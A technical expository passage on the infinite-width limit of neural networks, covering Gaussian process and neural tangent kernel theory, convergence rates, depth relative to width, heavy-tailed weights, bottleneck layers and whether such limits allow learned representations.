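Common training practices can also take a wide network away from its limit. The kernel description of gradient descent assumes that the weights stay near their random starting values, but weight decay pulls them towards zero, and a large learning rate can push them away from where they started. With weight decay and early stopping, the flattened convolutional network's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 75.9% under one scaling of its weights, well above the accuracy of its kernels.

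Getting closer to the limit can even be harmful. A convolutional layer uses the same filters everywhere, so its activations shift when the image does. In the infinite-width limit, the flattened network gets no benefit from this. When Lee and colleagues shifted the test images, the flattened network with 512 channels lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected one, while a version with 128 channels and weight decay lost it much more slowly.

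### How fast the gap closes

A theorem about the rate of convergence needs a distance between distributions, and the results use several:

- The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.
- The Kolmogorov distance only considers events of the form "the output is at most t".
- The convex distance considers convex sets of output lists.
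- The Wasserstein distance pairs draws from one distribution with draws from the other as closely as possible, then takes the average gap between partners. The quadratic version takes the root mean square gap.

For a network of fixed depth whose hidden layers all have width n, the main results are:

| Network | Inputs | Distance | Bound shrinks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, normal weights, invertible kernel matrix | fixed finite set | total variation, Wasserstein | 1/n |
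| Random, normal weights, any kernel matrix | fixed finite set | quadratic Wasserstein | 1/√n |
| Random, general weights | one, or a fixed finite set | Kolmogorov and Wasserstein for one, convex for several | 1/√n |
| Random, normal weights, one hidden layer, polynomial φ | a whole bounded region | quadratic Wasserstein, largest error over the region | 1/√n |
| Trained, one hidden layer | one test input | quadratic Wasserstein | √(log n/n) |

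Favaro and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1/n is the best possible rate for normal weights and a single input. The earlier ReLU example, with σ_w² = 2 and no bias, shows where this rate comes from. Its output has a random variance V, with mean 1 and variance 5/n. Over many networks, the errors in V mostly cancel, leaving an error proportional to the variance of V. For example, the average fourth power of the output is 3(1 + 5/n), compared with 3 for a standard normal distribution.

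These theorems describe the distribution over all random networks, and a single network is further from its limit. At a width of 10,000, the fourth moment is 0.05% too large, but V in a single network is typically off by about 2%. This second error shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n, and is the relevant one for whether two runs have the same kernel.

Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, proves a rate of 1/√n for any fixed depth without assuming normal weights. The best comparable earlier bound, by Balasubramanian and Ross, shrank only like n^(−1/6), even with one hidden layer. Celli's theorem still requires normal biases and a φ with bounded slope. The weights must also have many finite moments. With three hidden layers and one input, for example, the 80th must be finite. Bounded weights satisfy this condition, but heavy-tailed ones may not.

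Celli's bound is explicit enough to let the depth grow with the width n, but only like the cube root of log₂ n. This growth is very slow, since the cube root is only about 2.7 at a width of a million. The bound is also far too loose to use for choosing a width. A Kolmogorov distance is never more than 1, but one factor in the bound, 7 × 2^(4L+16) for L hidden layers, already exceeds seven million when L = 1.

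Wiederhold and colleagues studied a bound by Basteri and Trevisan and showed that, for one hidden layer and a polynomial φ, the total error over N inputs is at most of order √(N/n). The root mean square error per input is therefore of order 1/√n however many inputs there are, although the width must grow faster than the dataset for the bound on the total to be useful. The per-input rate allowed them to extend the result to every input in a bounded region at once. For deep networks with a smooth φ, the corresponding result by Favaro and colleagues has a rate of only n^(−1/8). Wiederhold and colleagues also mention work by Agazzi and colleagues (2026) that proves the 1/√n rate for a very broad class of architectures on a fixed set of inputs.

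All of these results are about untrained networks. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan, 2025) extends the analysis to networks trained by gradient descent on the squared error. After training for any fixed time, the output at a test input is within about √(log n/n) of a Gaussian process. This process is generally not the NNGP posterior, since its mean and covariance also involve the NTK. The bound still vanishes if the training time grows like a power of the width.

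Their proof compares the network with its linear approximation around the initial weights, then compares that approximation with the Gaussian process. The theorem therefore applies to the lazy regime, in which hidden representations barely change from their random start while the output fits the data. It covers smooth bounded nonlinearities such as tanh but not the ReLU, and the case of several hidden layers is still open. In a numerical check, Mosig García and colleagues trained 10,000 networks on a single training point at each of several widths from 2 to 256. The distance to the Gaussian process fell roughly as a power of the width.

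### Depth relative to width

Matthews and colleagues found that deeper networks needed more width, and the bias-free ReLU network explains why. Let V now be the variance of the output given all L hidden layers. Doubling every pre-activation in a ReLU layer doubles every activation, so each layer multiplies the variance it receives by a random factor. The L factors are independent, and each has mean 1 and variance 5/n. Their product V has mean 1 and variance

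(1 + 5/n)^L − 1 ≈ e^(5L/n) − 1

The spread therefore depends on the ratio L/n. If the depth stays fixed, it vanishes as the network widens. If the depth grows in proportion to the width, it does not:

| Width | Standard deviation of V, 10 hidden layers | Standard deviation of V, depth one tenth of width |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.81 |

Suppose L/n approaches a constant α. The logarithm of V is a sum of many small independent terms, so it becomes normal. Celli quotes the resulting limit for the output at one input, which up to a constant is

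Z₁ exp(−μ + √μ Z₂), with μ = 5α/4

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. Only α = 0 gives a normal distribution. With α = 1, V is about 0.08 in a typical network, while a few networks have such large values that the average is still 1. The layer's kernel stays random in this limit, so two untrained networks with different seeds have different kernels however wide they are.

The same formula gives V a standard deviation of 0.58 for three layers of 50 units, the shape Matthews and colleagues used in their Bayesian comparison. Their networks had biases, which reduce the spread. An error in the overall scale of the kernel has little effect on the posterior mean when the noise is small, because the scale cancels in the formula for the mean. This may partly explain why such narrow networks agreed so well with the Gaussian process.

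The NTK behaves similarly. According to *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025), Hanin and Nica showed in 2020 that it fluctuates strongly when the depth is large relative to the width. A deep network can therefore have a random NTK at initialisation even if every layer is wide. St-Arnaud and colleagues note that the ratio of depth to width is normally small in practice. For example, it was 3/2,048 in the fully connected networks of the 2020 study.

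Many deep networks also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Write h for the n values entering a layer and s for the size of the new contribution:

new h = h + s W φ(h)

With ReLU units and weights of variance 2/n, each layer changes the squared length of h by a random proportion whose variance is about 4s²/n when s is small. If s is fixed, every layer adds variance of order 1/n, so the total still grows with L/n. Li, Nica and Roy (2021) found that ReLU residual networks of this kind have a limit similar to the one above, with a log-normal factor that depends on L/n. Lee and colleagues also cite experiments by Goldblum and colleagues in which wide residual networks did not behave as the infinite-width theory predicts.

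If s instead shrinks with depth as 1/√L, each of the L layers contributes a variance of about 4/(Ln), for a total of about 4/n. The smaller terms also add up to order 1/n. The kernel's fluctuations then depend only on the width, even when the network is as deep as it is wide.

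## What averages out as width grows, and what stays random?

In a random network of fixed depth, the kernel of each hidden layer converges to a fixed value as the layers widen, but the output function remains just as random. Two untrained runs can therefore have almost the same representations and still compute unrelated functions.

### The averaging argument

Take two untrained networks with the same architecture and different seeds.

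1. In the first hidden layer, the weights and bias of each unit are an independent draw from one distribution. The draw determines how the unit responds to every input. Both networks use the same distribution.
2. The layer's kernel at two inputs x and x′ is the average of aⱼ(x)aⱼ(x′) over the units j.
3. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches E[a(x)a(x′)] as the layer widens. The limit depends on the distribution, the nonlinearity and the two inputs, but not on the seed.
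4. The two networks therefore approach the same first-layer kernel, even if no unit in one resembles any unit in the other.
5. With normal weights, each layer affects the next only through its kernel, as in the chain of layer kernels above. Steps 2 to 4 therefore apply again at every later hidden layer.

Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, give the law-of-large-numbers argument for one layer of random units and trace it to Rahimi and Recht (2007). The weights can have almost any distribution, as long as its fourth moments are finite and the nonlinearity has a bounded slope. The paper credits Daniely and colleagues (2016) with extending the argument to deep networks at initialisation. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, also attribute the convergence of random features to the law of large numbers,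 but only in simplified settings. For more realistic networks, they look to other causes, such as structure in the data.

Step 5 is the one most exposed to training, which makes each layer's weights depend on the layer below.

### How close are two random networks?

Consider one layer of n ReLU units without biases, and two orthogonal inputs scaled so that each unit's pre-activations z and z′ are independent standard normal numbers. Multiplying the kernel by 2, as σ_w² = 2 does, gives its diagonal entries a mean of 1. The entry for the two inputs is then

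(2/n) Σⱼ φ(zⱼ)φ(zⱼ′)

A single term 2φ(z)φ(z′) has mean 1/π, or 0.318, as in the earlier calculation. Its average square is 4 × ½ × ½ = 1, because the ReLU halves the average square of each pre-activation. Subtracting the squared mean leaves a variance of 0.899 and a standard deviation of 0.948. The average over n independent units has standard deviation 0.948/√n, which is 0.095 at width 100, almost a third of the mean, and 0.0095 at width 10,000. The difference between two networks' averages is typically √2 times as large, because both averages vary randomly.

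CKA combines the errors in all the entries. With only two inputs it is always 1, because centring leaves a single number in each kernel and CKA ignores scale. So take m inputs, all orthogonal to each other. After centring, the limiting kernel has m − 1 equal eigenvalues of 1 − 1/π, so its squared entries add up to about m(1 − 1/π)². The errors are small but there are about m² of them, each with variance (1 − 1/π)²/n, and their squares add up to about m²(1 − 1/π)²/n. The errors in the two networks are independent. They mostly cancel in the numerator of CKA, but they enlarge the denominator, which gives

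CKA ≈ 1/(1 + m/n)

| Width n | Standard deviation of one kernel entry | CKA with 100 inputs | CKA with 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.0095 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

So two networks with the same limiting kernel can have a low CKA if the inputs outnumber the units. Orthogonal inputs are close to the worst case. For other inputs, roughly (Σλ)²/Σλ² replaces m in the formula, where the λ are the eigenvalues of the centred limiting kernel. This effective number of directions can be far smaller than m. Natural images vary much more in some directions than in others, so fairly narrow random networks can have a high CKA on them.

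Two untrained networks can have a CKA close to 1, so a high score between trained networks is not by itself evidence that they learned the same thing. Experimenters need to compare it with the score of the same networks before training.

### Equal kernels mean equal representations up to a rotation

The kernel contains every length and angle among the activation vectors, which is enough to reconstruct them up to a rotation. Let a(x) and b(x) be the activation vectors of two layers of equal width, and suppose their kernels agree on m inputs:

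a(xₚ) · a(x_q) = b(xₚ) · b(x_q) for all p and q

Define a map Q on combinations of the first network's activations by

Q(c₁a(x₁) + … + cₘa(xₘ)) = c₁b(x₁) + … + cₘb(xₘ)

This definition would fail if two lists of coefficients gave the same vector on the left but different vectors on the right. Subtracting one list from the other would then give coefficients c for which Σ cₚa(xₚ) is zero and Σ cₚb(xₚ) is not. But the squared length of Σ cₚb(xₚ) is

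Σ cₚc_q b(xₚ) · b(x_q) = Σ cₚc_q a(xₚ) · a(x_q)

and the right-hand side is the squared length of Σ cₚa(xₚ), which is zero. So the definition is consistent, and the same calculation shows that Q preserves all lengths and angles.

The activations may not span the whole n-dimensional space, but both networks have the same number of unused directions, so we can complete Q with any rotation that takes one network's unused directions onto the other's. Q is then a rotation of the full space that takes a(xₚ) to b(xₚ) for every input. Conversely, if such a rotation exists, the activations have the same inner products in both networks, because rotations don't change inner products.

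When the kernels agree only approximately, the rotated activations also agree only approximately. Guth and colleagues prove a version of this for wide random layers. In the infinite-width limit, the seed changes only the rotation of such a representation.

### What differs between runs at every width

**Individual units.** Unit 7 of one run is unrelated to unit 7 of the other, and searching for a better partner hardly helps if the inputs have many dimensions. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries. Take a first-layer unit in one network and look for the unit with the most similar weights among 10,000 in the other. The cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors will be about 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match. Finding a partner with a cosine of 0.9 would take a layer of more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ units. (The units' responses to real images can be more similar than their weights,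 because the images don't vary equally in all directions.)

As the width n grows, each weight in one run gets closer to its counterpart in another, but only because both shrink towards zero like 1/√n. For a whole weight matrix between wide layers, the distance between the two runs remains about √2 times the norm of either matrix however wide the layers are, as expected for unrelated matrices.

The output function stays random as width grows, even if the kernels of two networks agree exactly, so that b(x) = Qa(x). If the first network has output weights v, the second would compute the same function with output weights Qv, because Qv · Qa(x) = v · a(x). But its output weights are drawn independently. In the ReLU example with σ_w² = 2, each output has variance 1 at an input of this size, so the difference between the two outputs has standard deviation 1.41, whether the width is 100 or 10,000.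 As width grows, the two functions approach independent draws from the same Gaussian process.

The output's randomness disappears if the hidden layers stay frozen and the output weights are fitted by least squares with a penalty on their size. The prediction is then the posterior mean from the Gaussian process formula, with s² now setting the strength of the penalty. It depends on the hidden layers only through their kernel, so two runs of a wide network give nearly the same predictions.

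Before training, the output stays random as width grows because the output weights have size 1/√n. If they had size 1/n, the initial function would be zero everywhere at infinite width, as Simon and colleagues note for the feature-learning limit. The hidden kernels at initialisation are the same under both scalings.

### Heavy-tailed weights

Matthews and colleagues remark that avoiding the Gaussian process limit requires breaking one of the main conditions of the central limit theorem: independence, bounded variance or a large number of terms. Neal studied weights with infinite variance, which break the bounded-variance condition.

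Neal used stable distributions. If N independent numbers have a symmetric stable distribution with index α, their sum divided by N^(1/α) has the same distribution as each of them. The normal distribution has α = 2. For α below 2, the variance is infinite, and a few terms can make up much of the sum however many terms there are. The Cauchy distribution has α = 1, and the average of a million Cauchy-distributed numbers is as spread out as a single one.

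Neal's example is a layer of N tanh units with Cauchy output weights, whose scale shrinks as 1/N. As N grows, most of the weights become tiny, but the largest ones do not go to zero. Neal considered this an advantage because it allows some hidden units to represent features found in the data. With Gaussian weights, no unit can do this because the hidden units are "individually of no importance".

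Der and Lee (2005) proved in *Beyond Gaussian Processes* that networks with output weights drawn from a stable distribution converge to stable processes, in which stable distributions replace the normal distributions of a Gaussian process. *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks* (2020) extended this to deep networks. *α-Stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks* (2021) showed that the weights need not follow a stable distribution exactly, as long as suitably scaled sums of them approach one.

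It takes some care to say which kernel becomes random. In Neal's example the ordinary kernel of the hidden layer still settles, because tanh activations lie between −1 and 1 and the law of large numbers applies to them as before. The quantity that stays random is the weighted kernel

Σⱼ vⱼ² aⱼ(x)aⱼ(x′)

which measures how similarly the units respond after taking account of their influence on the output. With normal output weights it approaches σ_w² times the ordinary kernel. With Cauchy weights a few terms dominate, and those terms belong to different units in each run. In a deep ReLU network with such weights throughout, the ordinary kernel fails too. Pre-activations from the second layer on have infinite variance, the ReLU passes large positive values through unchanged, and the average over units has no finite limit.

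A stable weight can be written as a normal number times a random scale. Given the hidden units and all the scales, the output is normal, so the limit is a Gaussian process with a random kernel. Neal saw no feasible way to make predictions directly from the limiting process, but *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) uses this conditionally normal form to do so for one hidden layer. *Wide stable neural networks* (2024) mentions using heavy-tailed networks as priors in reconstruction problems where sharp edges need to be preserved.

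*Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (Lee, Ayed and colleagues, 2022) studies a related model in which the randomness is easy to calculate. All the weights leaving unit j share a random variance λⱼ. If λⱼ is 1 with probability 2/n and 0 otherwise, the variances in a layer of n units add up to 2 on average, as in the standard ReLU network. But the number of units that influence the output stays random, approaching a Poisson distribution with mean 2 as the width grows. For the two orthogonal inputs above, the covariance of the output given the hidden layer still has mean 0.318, but its standard deviation is about 0.71 at every large width, compared with 0.0095 for the standard network at width 10,000. In about 13.5% of the networks, no unit influences the output, so the output is zero for every input.

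Their general result is that the limit is an ordinary Gaussian process if no single unit keeps a noticeable share of the sum of the λⱼ as the layer widens. Otherwise, the limit is a mixture of Gaussian processes, meaning that each network has its own random kernel. Heavy-tailed λⱼ can still give an ordinary Gaussian process. In one of their examples, the λⱼ follow an inverse gamma distribution with mean 2/n and infinite variance, but even the largest weight goes to zero, so the limit is the same Gaussian process as with independent normal weights.

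In the mixture case, a network's outputs remain dependent because they share its random kernel. The network is also compressible. Removing any fixed proportion of its units, chosen as those with the smallest λⱼ, has an effect on the output that vanishes as the width grows. In a standard random network, each unit has about the same small effect, so removing half of them does change the function. The trade-off is that the averaging argument works best when individual units are negligible, which Neal wanted to avoid.

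*α-Stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks* acknowledges that heavy-tailed initial weights are uncommon. Heavy-tailed weights may be more relevant to trained networks, since *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks* cites evidence of them in pre-trained convolutional networks.

### Narrow layers

A bottleneck is a hidden layer that stays at a fixed width h while the others widen. Autoencoders, which compress and then reconstruct their inputs, often have one, as do networks with word-embedding layers. The bottleneck's kernel is an average over only h units, so it stays random even as the other layers widen.

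In a ReLU network with σ_w² = 2 and no biases, if an input's pre-activations in the bottleneck have variance 1, the earlier formula gives its diagonal kernel entry a mean of 1 and a variance of 5/h. With 10 units, the standard deviation is 0.71. Wide layers above the bottleneck add almost no randomness, but they pass this variation on. The kernels of two runs therefore agree in the wide layers below the bottleneck and differ from the bottleneck onwards.

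*Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes* (Agrawal, Papamarkou and Hinkle, 2020) proves that the limit is a composition of Gaussian processes, called a deep Gaussian process. The wide layers below the bottleneck produce h random functions, whose values become the input to another random function. The resulting composition is generally not a Gaussian process.

Each wide part of the network converges to a Gaussian process on its own, but that isn't enough to prove the result. The input to the upper part is random and changes as the lower part widens, so it could land on a narrow spike of the kind described earlier, even if the upper part converges at each fixed input. Agrawal and colleagues therefore had to show that the upper part converges uniformly enough over its inputs.

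A bottleneck also preserves the dependence between outputs that otherwise disappears in the infinite-width limit. In the ReLU example with a bottleneck of h units, the squares of two outputs at the same input have correlation 5/(2h + 15), which is 0.14 for 10 units and goes to zero as the bottleneck widens. Agrawal and colleagues find that this dependence can survive infinitely many wide layers above the bottleneck, depending on the weight variance. When it does, the network can also still distinguish between inputs, whereas a ReLU network without a bottleneck cannot at infinite depth.

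They also found that narrowing one hidden layer of a neural network Gaussian process could make the observed data more probable under the model on three example datasets. A plausible reason is that the narrow layer makes the kernel random, so conditioning on the data can favour networks whose kernels suit the task. Without the narrow layer, the kernel is the same in every network, and conditioning on the data cannot change it.

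## Does the Gaussian process limit leave room for learned representations?

In the Gaussian process limit, where the network is infinitely wide, fitting the data changes the network's outputs but not the kernel of any hidden layer. This is true whether one conditions the random weights on the data or adjusts them with gradient descent. For gradient descent, it depends on the usual scaling, in which weights have size 1/√n.

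### Bayesian inference

In the Bayesian setting, the counterpart of a run is one draw of all the weights from the posterior. Let S stand for the kernel matrices of the hidden layers, over the training inputs and any other inputs of interest. Given S, the output is normal with a known covariance, so the m observed targets y carry information about the hidden kernels only through

p(S | y) = p(S) p(y | S) / p(y)

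Suppose the targets have noise of variance s². Then p(y | S) is never more than c = (2πs²)^(−m/2), whatever S is, which gives

P(S is far from its limit | y) ≤ c × P(S is far from its limit) / p(y)

where "far" means further than any fixed distance. As the layers widen, c stays the same, and p(y) approaches the density that the limiting Gaussian process gives to the targets, which is positive. The prior probability that S is far from its limit goes to zero by the law of large numbers, so the posterior probability does too. A fixed number of targets is a fixed amount of evidence, and the prior becomes more and more certain about the kernel.

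In the ReLU network with σ_w² = 2, no biases and one hidden layer, for example, the output variance V at a single input has mean 1 and variance 5/n, as before. If we observe, without noise, that the output there is 3, its distribution changes from a standard normal to that single value. The mean of V rises by roughly its prior variance times the slope of the log-likelihood, (5/n) × (3² − 1)/2 = 20/n, which is 0.02 at width 1,000 and 0.002 at width 10,000.

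The output weights account for the difference. Conditioning on the observation moves the mean of output weight j from 0 to 6aⱼ/n. At width 10,000 that shift is typically 3% of the weight's prior standard deviation, too little to notice in any one weight. But all the shifts move the output in the same direction, and together they add 3 to it.

The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) also concludes that, at infinite width, the posterior of every hidden layer equals its prior. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, used deep linear networks, in which φ(u) = u, to study how this result depends on the amount of evidence. When the number of outputs equals the width, the hidden kernels move towards the kernel of the targets. As the width grows beyond the number of outputs, they move back towards the prior.

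This result applies to typical draws from the posterior. Aitchison found that at the single most probable setting of the weights, however, the hidden kernels move towards the targets at every width. The two findings are compatible because the peak of a high-dimensional distribution contains almost none of its probability. For example, a normal prior peaks where all weights are zero, and no random network comes near that point. Gradient descent with weight decay searches for such a peak, which may be one reason weight decay took networks away from their kernel predictions in the 2020 experiments described earlier.

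### Gradient descent and the neural tangent kernel

Plain gradient descent doesn't condition on anything, so it needs an argument of its own. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, supplied one. Write each weight as σ_w/√n times a standard normal number, where n is the width of the layer below, treat the biases similarly, and let θ be the list of all the numbers to be trained. (Training the weights directly gives the same limit if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to the width.) Near the starting point θ₀, the output is approximately

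f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

where f₀ is the initial output and ∇f₀(x) lists its derivatives with respect to θ. This linearised network is linear in its weights, but it can still be a complicated function of x.

Now train on inputs x₁ to xₘ with targets y₁ to yₘ, using the squared error ½ Σₚ (f(xₚ) − yₚ)² and very small steps. Gradient descent moves θ at the rate −Σₚ ∇f₀(xₚ)(f(xₚ) − yₚ). Taking the inner product with ∇f₀(x) gives the rate at which the output at any input x changes:

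df(x)/dt = −Σₚ Θ(x, xₚ)(f(xₚ) − yₚ), with Θ(x, x′) = ∇f₀(x) · ∇f₀(x′)

Θ is the neural tangent kernel. It determines how much an error at one input changes the output at another.

The NTK is a sum over all the weights, so the law of large numbers applies to it as it did to the hidden kernels. Jacot and colleagues show that it converges to a fixed kernel, which in the notation used here follows the recursion

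Θ¹(x, x′) = K¹(x, x′)

Θˡ(x, x′) = Kˡ(x, x′) + σ_w² E[φ′(z)φ′(z′)] Θˡ⁻¹(x, x′)

where φ′, z and z′ mean the same as before. The first term comes from training the weights that feed layer l directly, and the second from training everything below them. In the ReLU example with one hidden layer, Θ(x, x) is 1 + 1 = 2. For two orthogonal inputs the second term vanishes, which leaves 0.318.

This analysis would be of little use if Θ changed during training. Jacot and colleagues prove that Θ stays constant over any fixed training time in the limit where the layers are widened one after another, provided φ is smooth. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) treats the case where all the layers widen together, and covers training of any length. It shows that if the learning rate is below a threshold set by the eigenvalues of Θ, the real network and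 its linearised version differ by at most order 1/√n throughout training.

### How the outputs change while the hidden kernels do not

Take the same ReLU network and train it on one input x₁ whose target is 1 above the initial output. The linearised equations then give the final change in every weight:

- Output weight j moves by aⱼ(x₁)/n. At width 10,000 this is typically half a percent of the weight's initial size. These changes raise the output by ½.
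- The pre-activation of each active hidden unit typically moves by 0.7/√n, or 0.007 at width 10,000, compared with an initial size of about 1. These changes raise the output by the other ½.

Training raises an active hidden unit's activation if its output weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative, so all these changes raise the output. Their effects on the hidden kernel mostly cancel, because about half of the active units change in each direction and the sign of a unit's output weight is independent of its activations. At this width, training changes the kernel entry for x₁, scaled to have mean 1, by about 2/n, or 0.0002. Two runs with different seeds already differ in that entry by about 0.03 before training, more than a hundred times as much.

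Jacot and colleagues call it "somewhat counterintuitive" that the hidden activations barely change, since people generally assume that the purpose of training is to turn them into good representations. They explain it as a collective effect, in which individual changes shrink as the number of units grows. The hidden weights still help fit the data, and in the example they account for half of the change in the output.

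Lee and colleagues measured these changes in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained for 131,072 steps on 128 MNIST images. As the width n grew, the relative change in the first and last weight matrices fell like 1/√n, and the relative change in the matrices between them fell like 1/n. The changes in the last hidden layer's kernel and in the NTK both fell at close to 1/n, faster than the theorem's 1/√n bound. In an experiment by Jacot and colleagues, 200 steps of training still noticeably inflated the NTK at a moderate width of 500 units per layer, but hardly changed it at 10,000.

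Training of this kind is the lazy regime, a name that Simon and colleagues trace to Chizat and colleagues (2019).

### The trained function and its differences between runs

With Θ constant, the equation for the output has an exact solution. Let X be the training inputs and Y their targets. The errors on the training inputs shrink as

f(X) − Y = e^(−Θ(X,X)t) (f₀(X) − Y)

so the network first learns the combinations of targets that belong to large eigenvalues of Θ(X, X). If all the eigenvalues are positive, the errors go to zero, and the output at any input x ends up at

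f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

Jacot and colleagues prove that the eigenvalues are positive when φ is not a polynomial, the network has a hidden layer, and the training inputs are distinct vectors of equal length.

If x is one of the training inputs, the two kernel factors pick out its entry in Y − f₀(X), the initial outputs cancel, and f(x) equals its target. All runs therefore agree there. Elsewhere, it helps to write w for the list of weights Θ(X, X)⁻¹Θ(X, x) and rearrange:

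f(x) = w · Y + [f₀(x) − w · f₀(X)]

The first term is the same in every run. The bracket is the part of the random initial function that training didn't remove, and its variance is

K(x, x) − 2 w · K(X, x) + w · K(X, X)w

where K is the NNGP kernel of the output. This is the variance between runs.

For example, suppose the ReLU network trains on a single input with target 1, and the test input has the same length but points in another direction. The table compares trained runs with draws from the Bayesian posterior.

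| Angle between test and training input | Mean after gradient descent | Standard deviation between runs | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 60° | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| 90° | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

At 60 degrees, two trained runs typically differ by 1.14, compared with 1.41 before training. More width wouldn't reduce this difference, even though both runs then have the same hidden kernels. So two networks can have identical representations, up to a rotation, and agree on all the training data while computing different functions. If the initial output were zero at every input, the bracket would vanish, so all runs would compute the same function.

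The case in which only the output layer trains makes it easier to understand where the difference comes from. Gradient descent then changes the output weights only along directions that the activations of the training inputs span. With m training inputs and n units there are at least n − m other directions, and along those the output weights keep their random initial values. New inputs have some component in these directions, which is where the runs disagree. (The penalised least squares fit described earlier removes this disagreement because the penalty shrinks those components to zero.)

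Lee and colleagues tested the formulas on 100 tanh networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, trained on 128 examples. Throughout training, the mean and variance of the networks' outputs matched the predictions along a line between two training inputs. When Jacot and colleagues trained networks on only four points of a circle, the distribution of outputs was already close to the prediction at a width of 50. Lee and colleagues found that the error of the linear approximation grows with the size of the dataset, though more width can make up for this.

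### Ensembles and Bayesian inference

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained from different seeds, and many people treat the variance of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. In general, this variance differs from the Bayesian posterior variance, because the posterior uses only the kernel K, whereas the trained networks start with covariance K and learn through Θ. The ensemble variance is never smaller than the posterior variance under K, because both are variances of f₀(x) minus a weighted sum of the initial outputs at the training inputs, and the posterior uses the weights that minimize this variance.

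When only the output layer trains, Θ equals K, and each trained network is an exact draw from the posterior, as Lee and colleagues note. Training the hidden layers as well leaves the hidden kernels unchanged, but the trained networks then no longer sample the posterior of any probabilistic model.

In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) connect this to random network distillation, a method of estimating uncertainty that needs less computation. It trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed, random network. The copy is good near the training inputs and poor elsewhere, so the squared error indicates how unfamiliar an input is. They show that, at infinite width, half of the expected squared error equals the variance of a deep ensemble. The error is halved because it starts as the difference of two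 independent random functions, which has twice the variance of one. With a suitable choice of the fixed network's function, the errors instead follow the posterior distribution of an exact Bayesian model, but centred at zero.

Their analysis of networks with several outputs matters more for the question of shared representations. In the lazy limit, the outputs of one network remain statistically independent of each other throughout training, although they all use the same hidden layers. A distillation model with K outputs is therefore as informative as an ensemble of K + 1 separately trained networks. Zanger and colleagues attribute this to the absence of feature learning. In this limit, two outputs on the same hidden layers differ as much as the outputs of two separate networks, which suggests that the hidden layers have little to do with differences between runs.

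### Agreement without learning

The Gaussian process limit therefore predicts that wide networks from different seeds have the same hidden kernels after training. But the kernels match for the same reason they do in untrained networks, and the data don't affect them. If we trained one network to recognise digits and another to reproduce random labels for the same images, the two would still have the same hidden kernels at infinite width.

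Experimenters can check whether a network is near the lazy limit by comparing each trained layer's kernel with the same layer's kernel at initialisation. In the limit the two kernels are equal, so their CKA is 1. If the kernels differ substantially, averaging over the initial weights is not enough to explain any agreement between runs.

The absence of learned representations also matters for transfer learning, in which people train a network on a large dataset and reuse its hidden layers for a task with less data. Aitchison points out that this is impossible in an infinite Bayesian network, since its top hidden kernel depends only on the architecture and the initial variances. After lazy training, if one freezes the hidden layers and fits a new output layer by penalised least squares, the predictions would likewise be the same as if nobody had trained the hidden layers.

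### The case against the limit

Long before the theorems for deep networks, researchers worried that the infinite-width limit removes what made neural networks interesting, their ability to learn features. In the 1990s Neal objected that no hidden unit represents a feature in this limit, and he hoped that Bayesian neural networks would offer more than Gaussian processes do. Matthews and colleagues report that David MacKay also asked what is lost when a single hidden layer becomes infinitely wide, and observed that a Gaussian process doesn't learn hidden features.

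Matthews and colleagues extend this objection to deep networks. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel has no learned hierarchy of representations, in which later layers build on features found by earlier ones, and many researchers consider such a hierarchy essential to the success of deep learning. Matthews and colleagues also consider learning the kernel's settings, such as the weight and bias variances, from the data. There are usually only a few of these settings, and they doubt that adjusting them could replace representation learning. I think they are right, because a few variances can change how quickly similarity falls off with distance but cannot, for example, make a network ignore the background of an image.

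Aitchison starts from a puzzle. Exact Bayesian inference is optimal if the prior is right, and wider networks usually do better in practice, yet infinite Bayesian networks lagged well behind the best finite ones. The proposed explanation is that their prior is too certain about the kernel. A Bayesian linear network with one hidden layer of H units illustrates this. Let X be the matrix of inputs, with d entries each, and W the first-layer weights, each with variance 1/d. Given W, the outputs have covariance

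XWWᵀXᵀ/H + s²I

so W acts as a set of adjustable kernel parameters, and the data can favour some values over others. As H grows, WWᵀ/H approaches a fixed multiple of the identity matrix. The kernel becomes the one for ordinary linear regression, and the hidden layer might as well not exist.

To test whether this hurts predictions, Aitchison generated targets with a small random network but gave the Bayesian model different inputs. In one version the generating network received inputs 100 times as large as the model's, and in another it received only the first of the four input entries. In both, adding hidden units improved the model's predictions up to a point and then made them worse. Because this toy problem was built to make the prior wrong, it shows only that too much width can hurt.

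Aitchison found more telling evidence in a realistic network, a ResNet (a convolutional network with residual connections) trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. The network had clearly left the lazy regime, since its representation was very different from that of the corresponding infinite network and close to the kernel of the labels, in which two images have similarity 1 if they belong to the same class and 0 otherwise.

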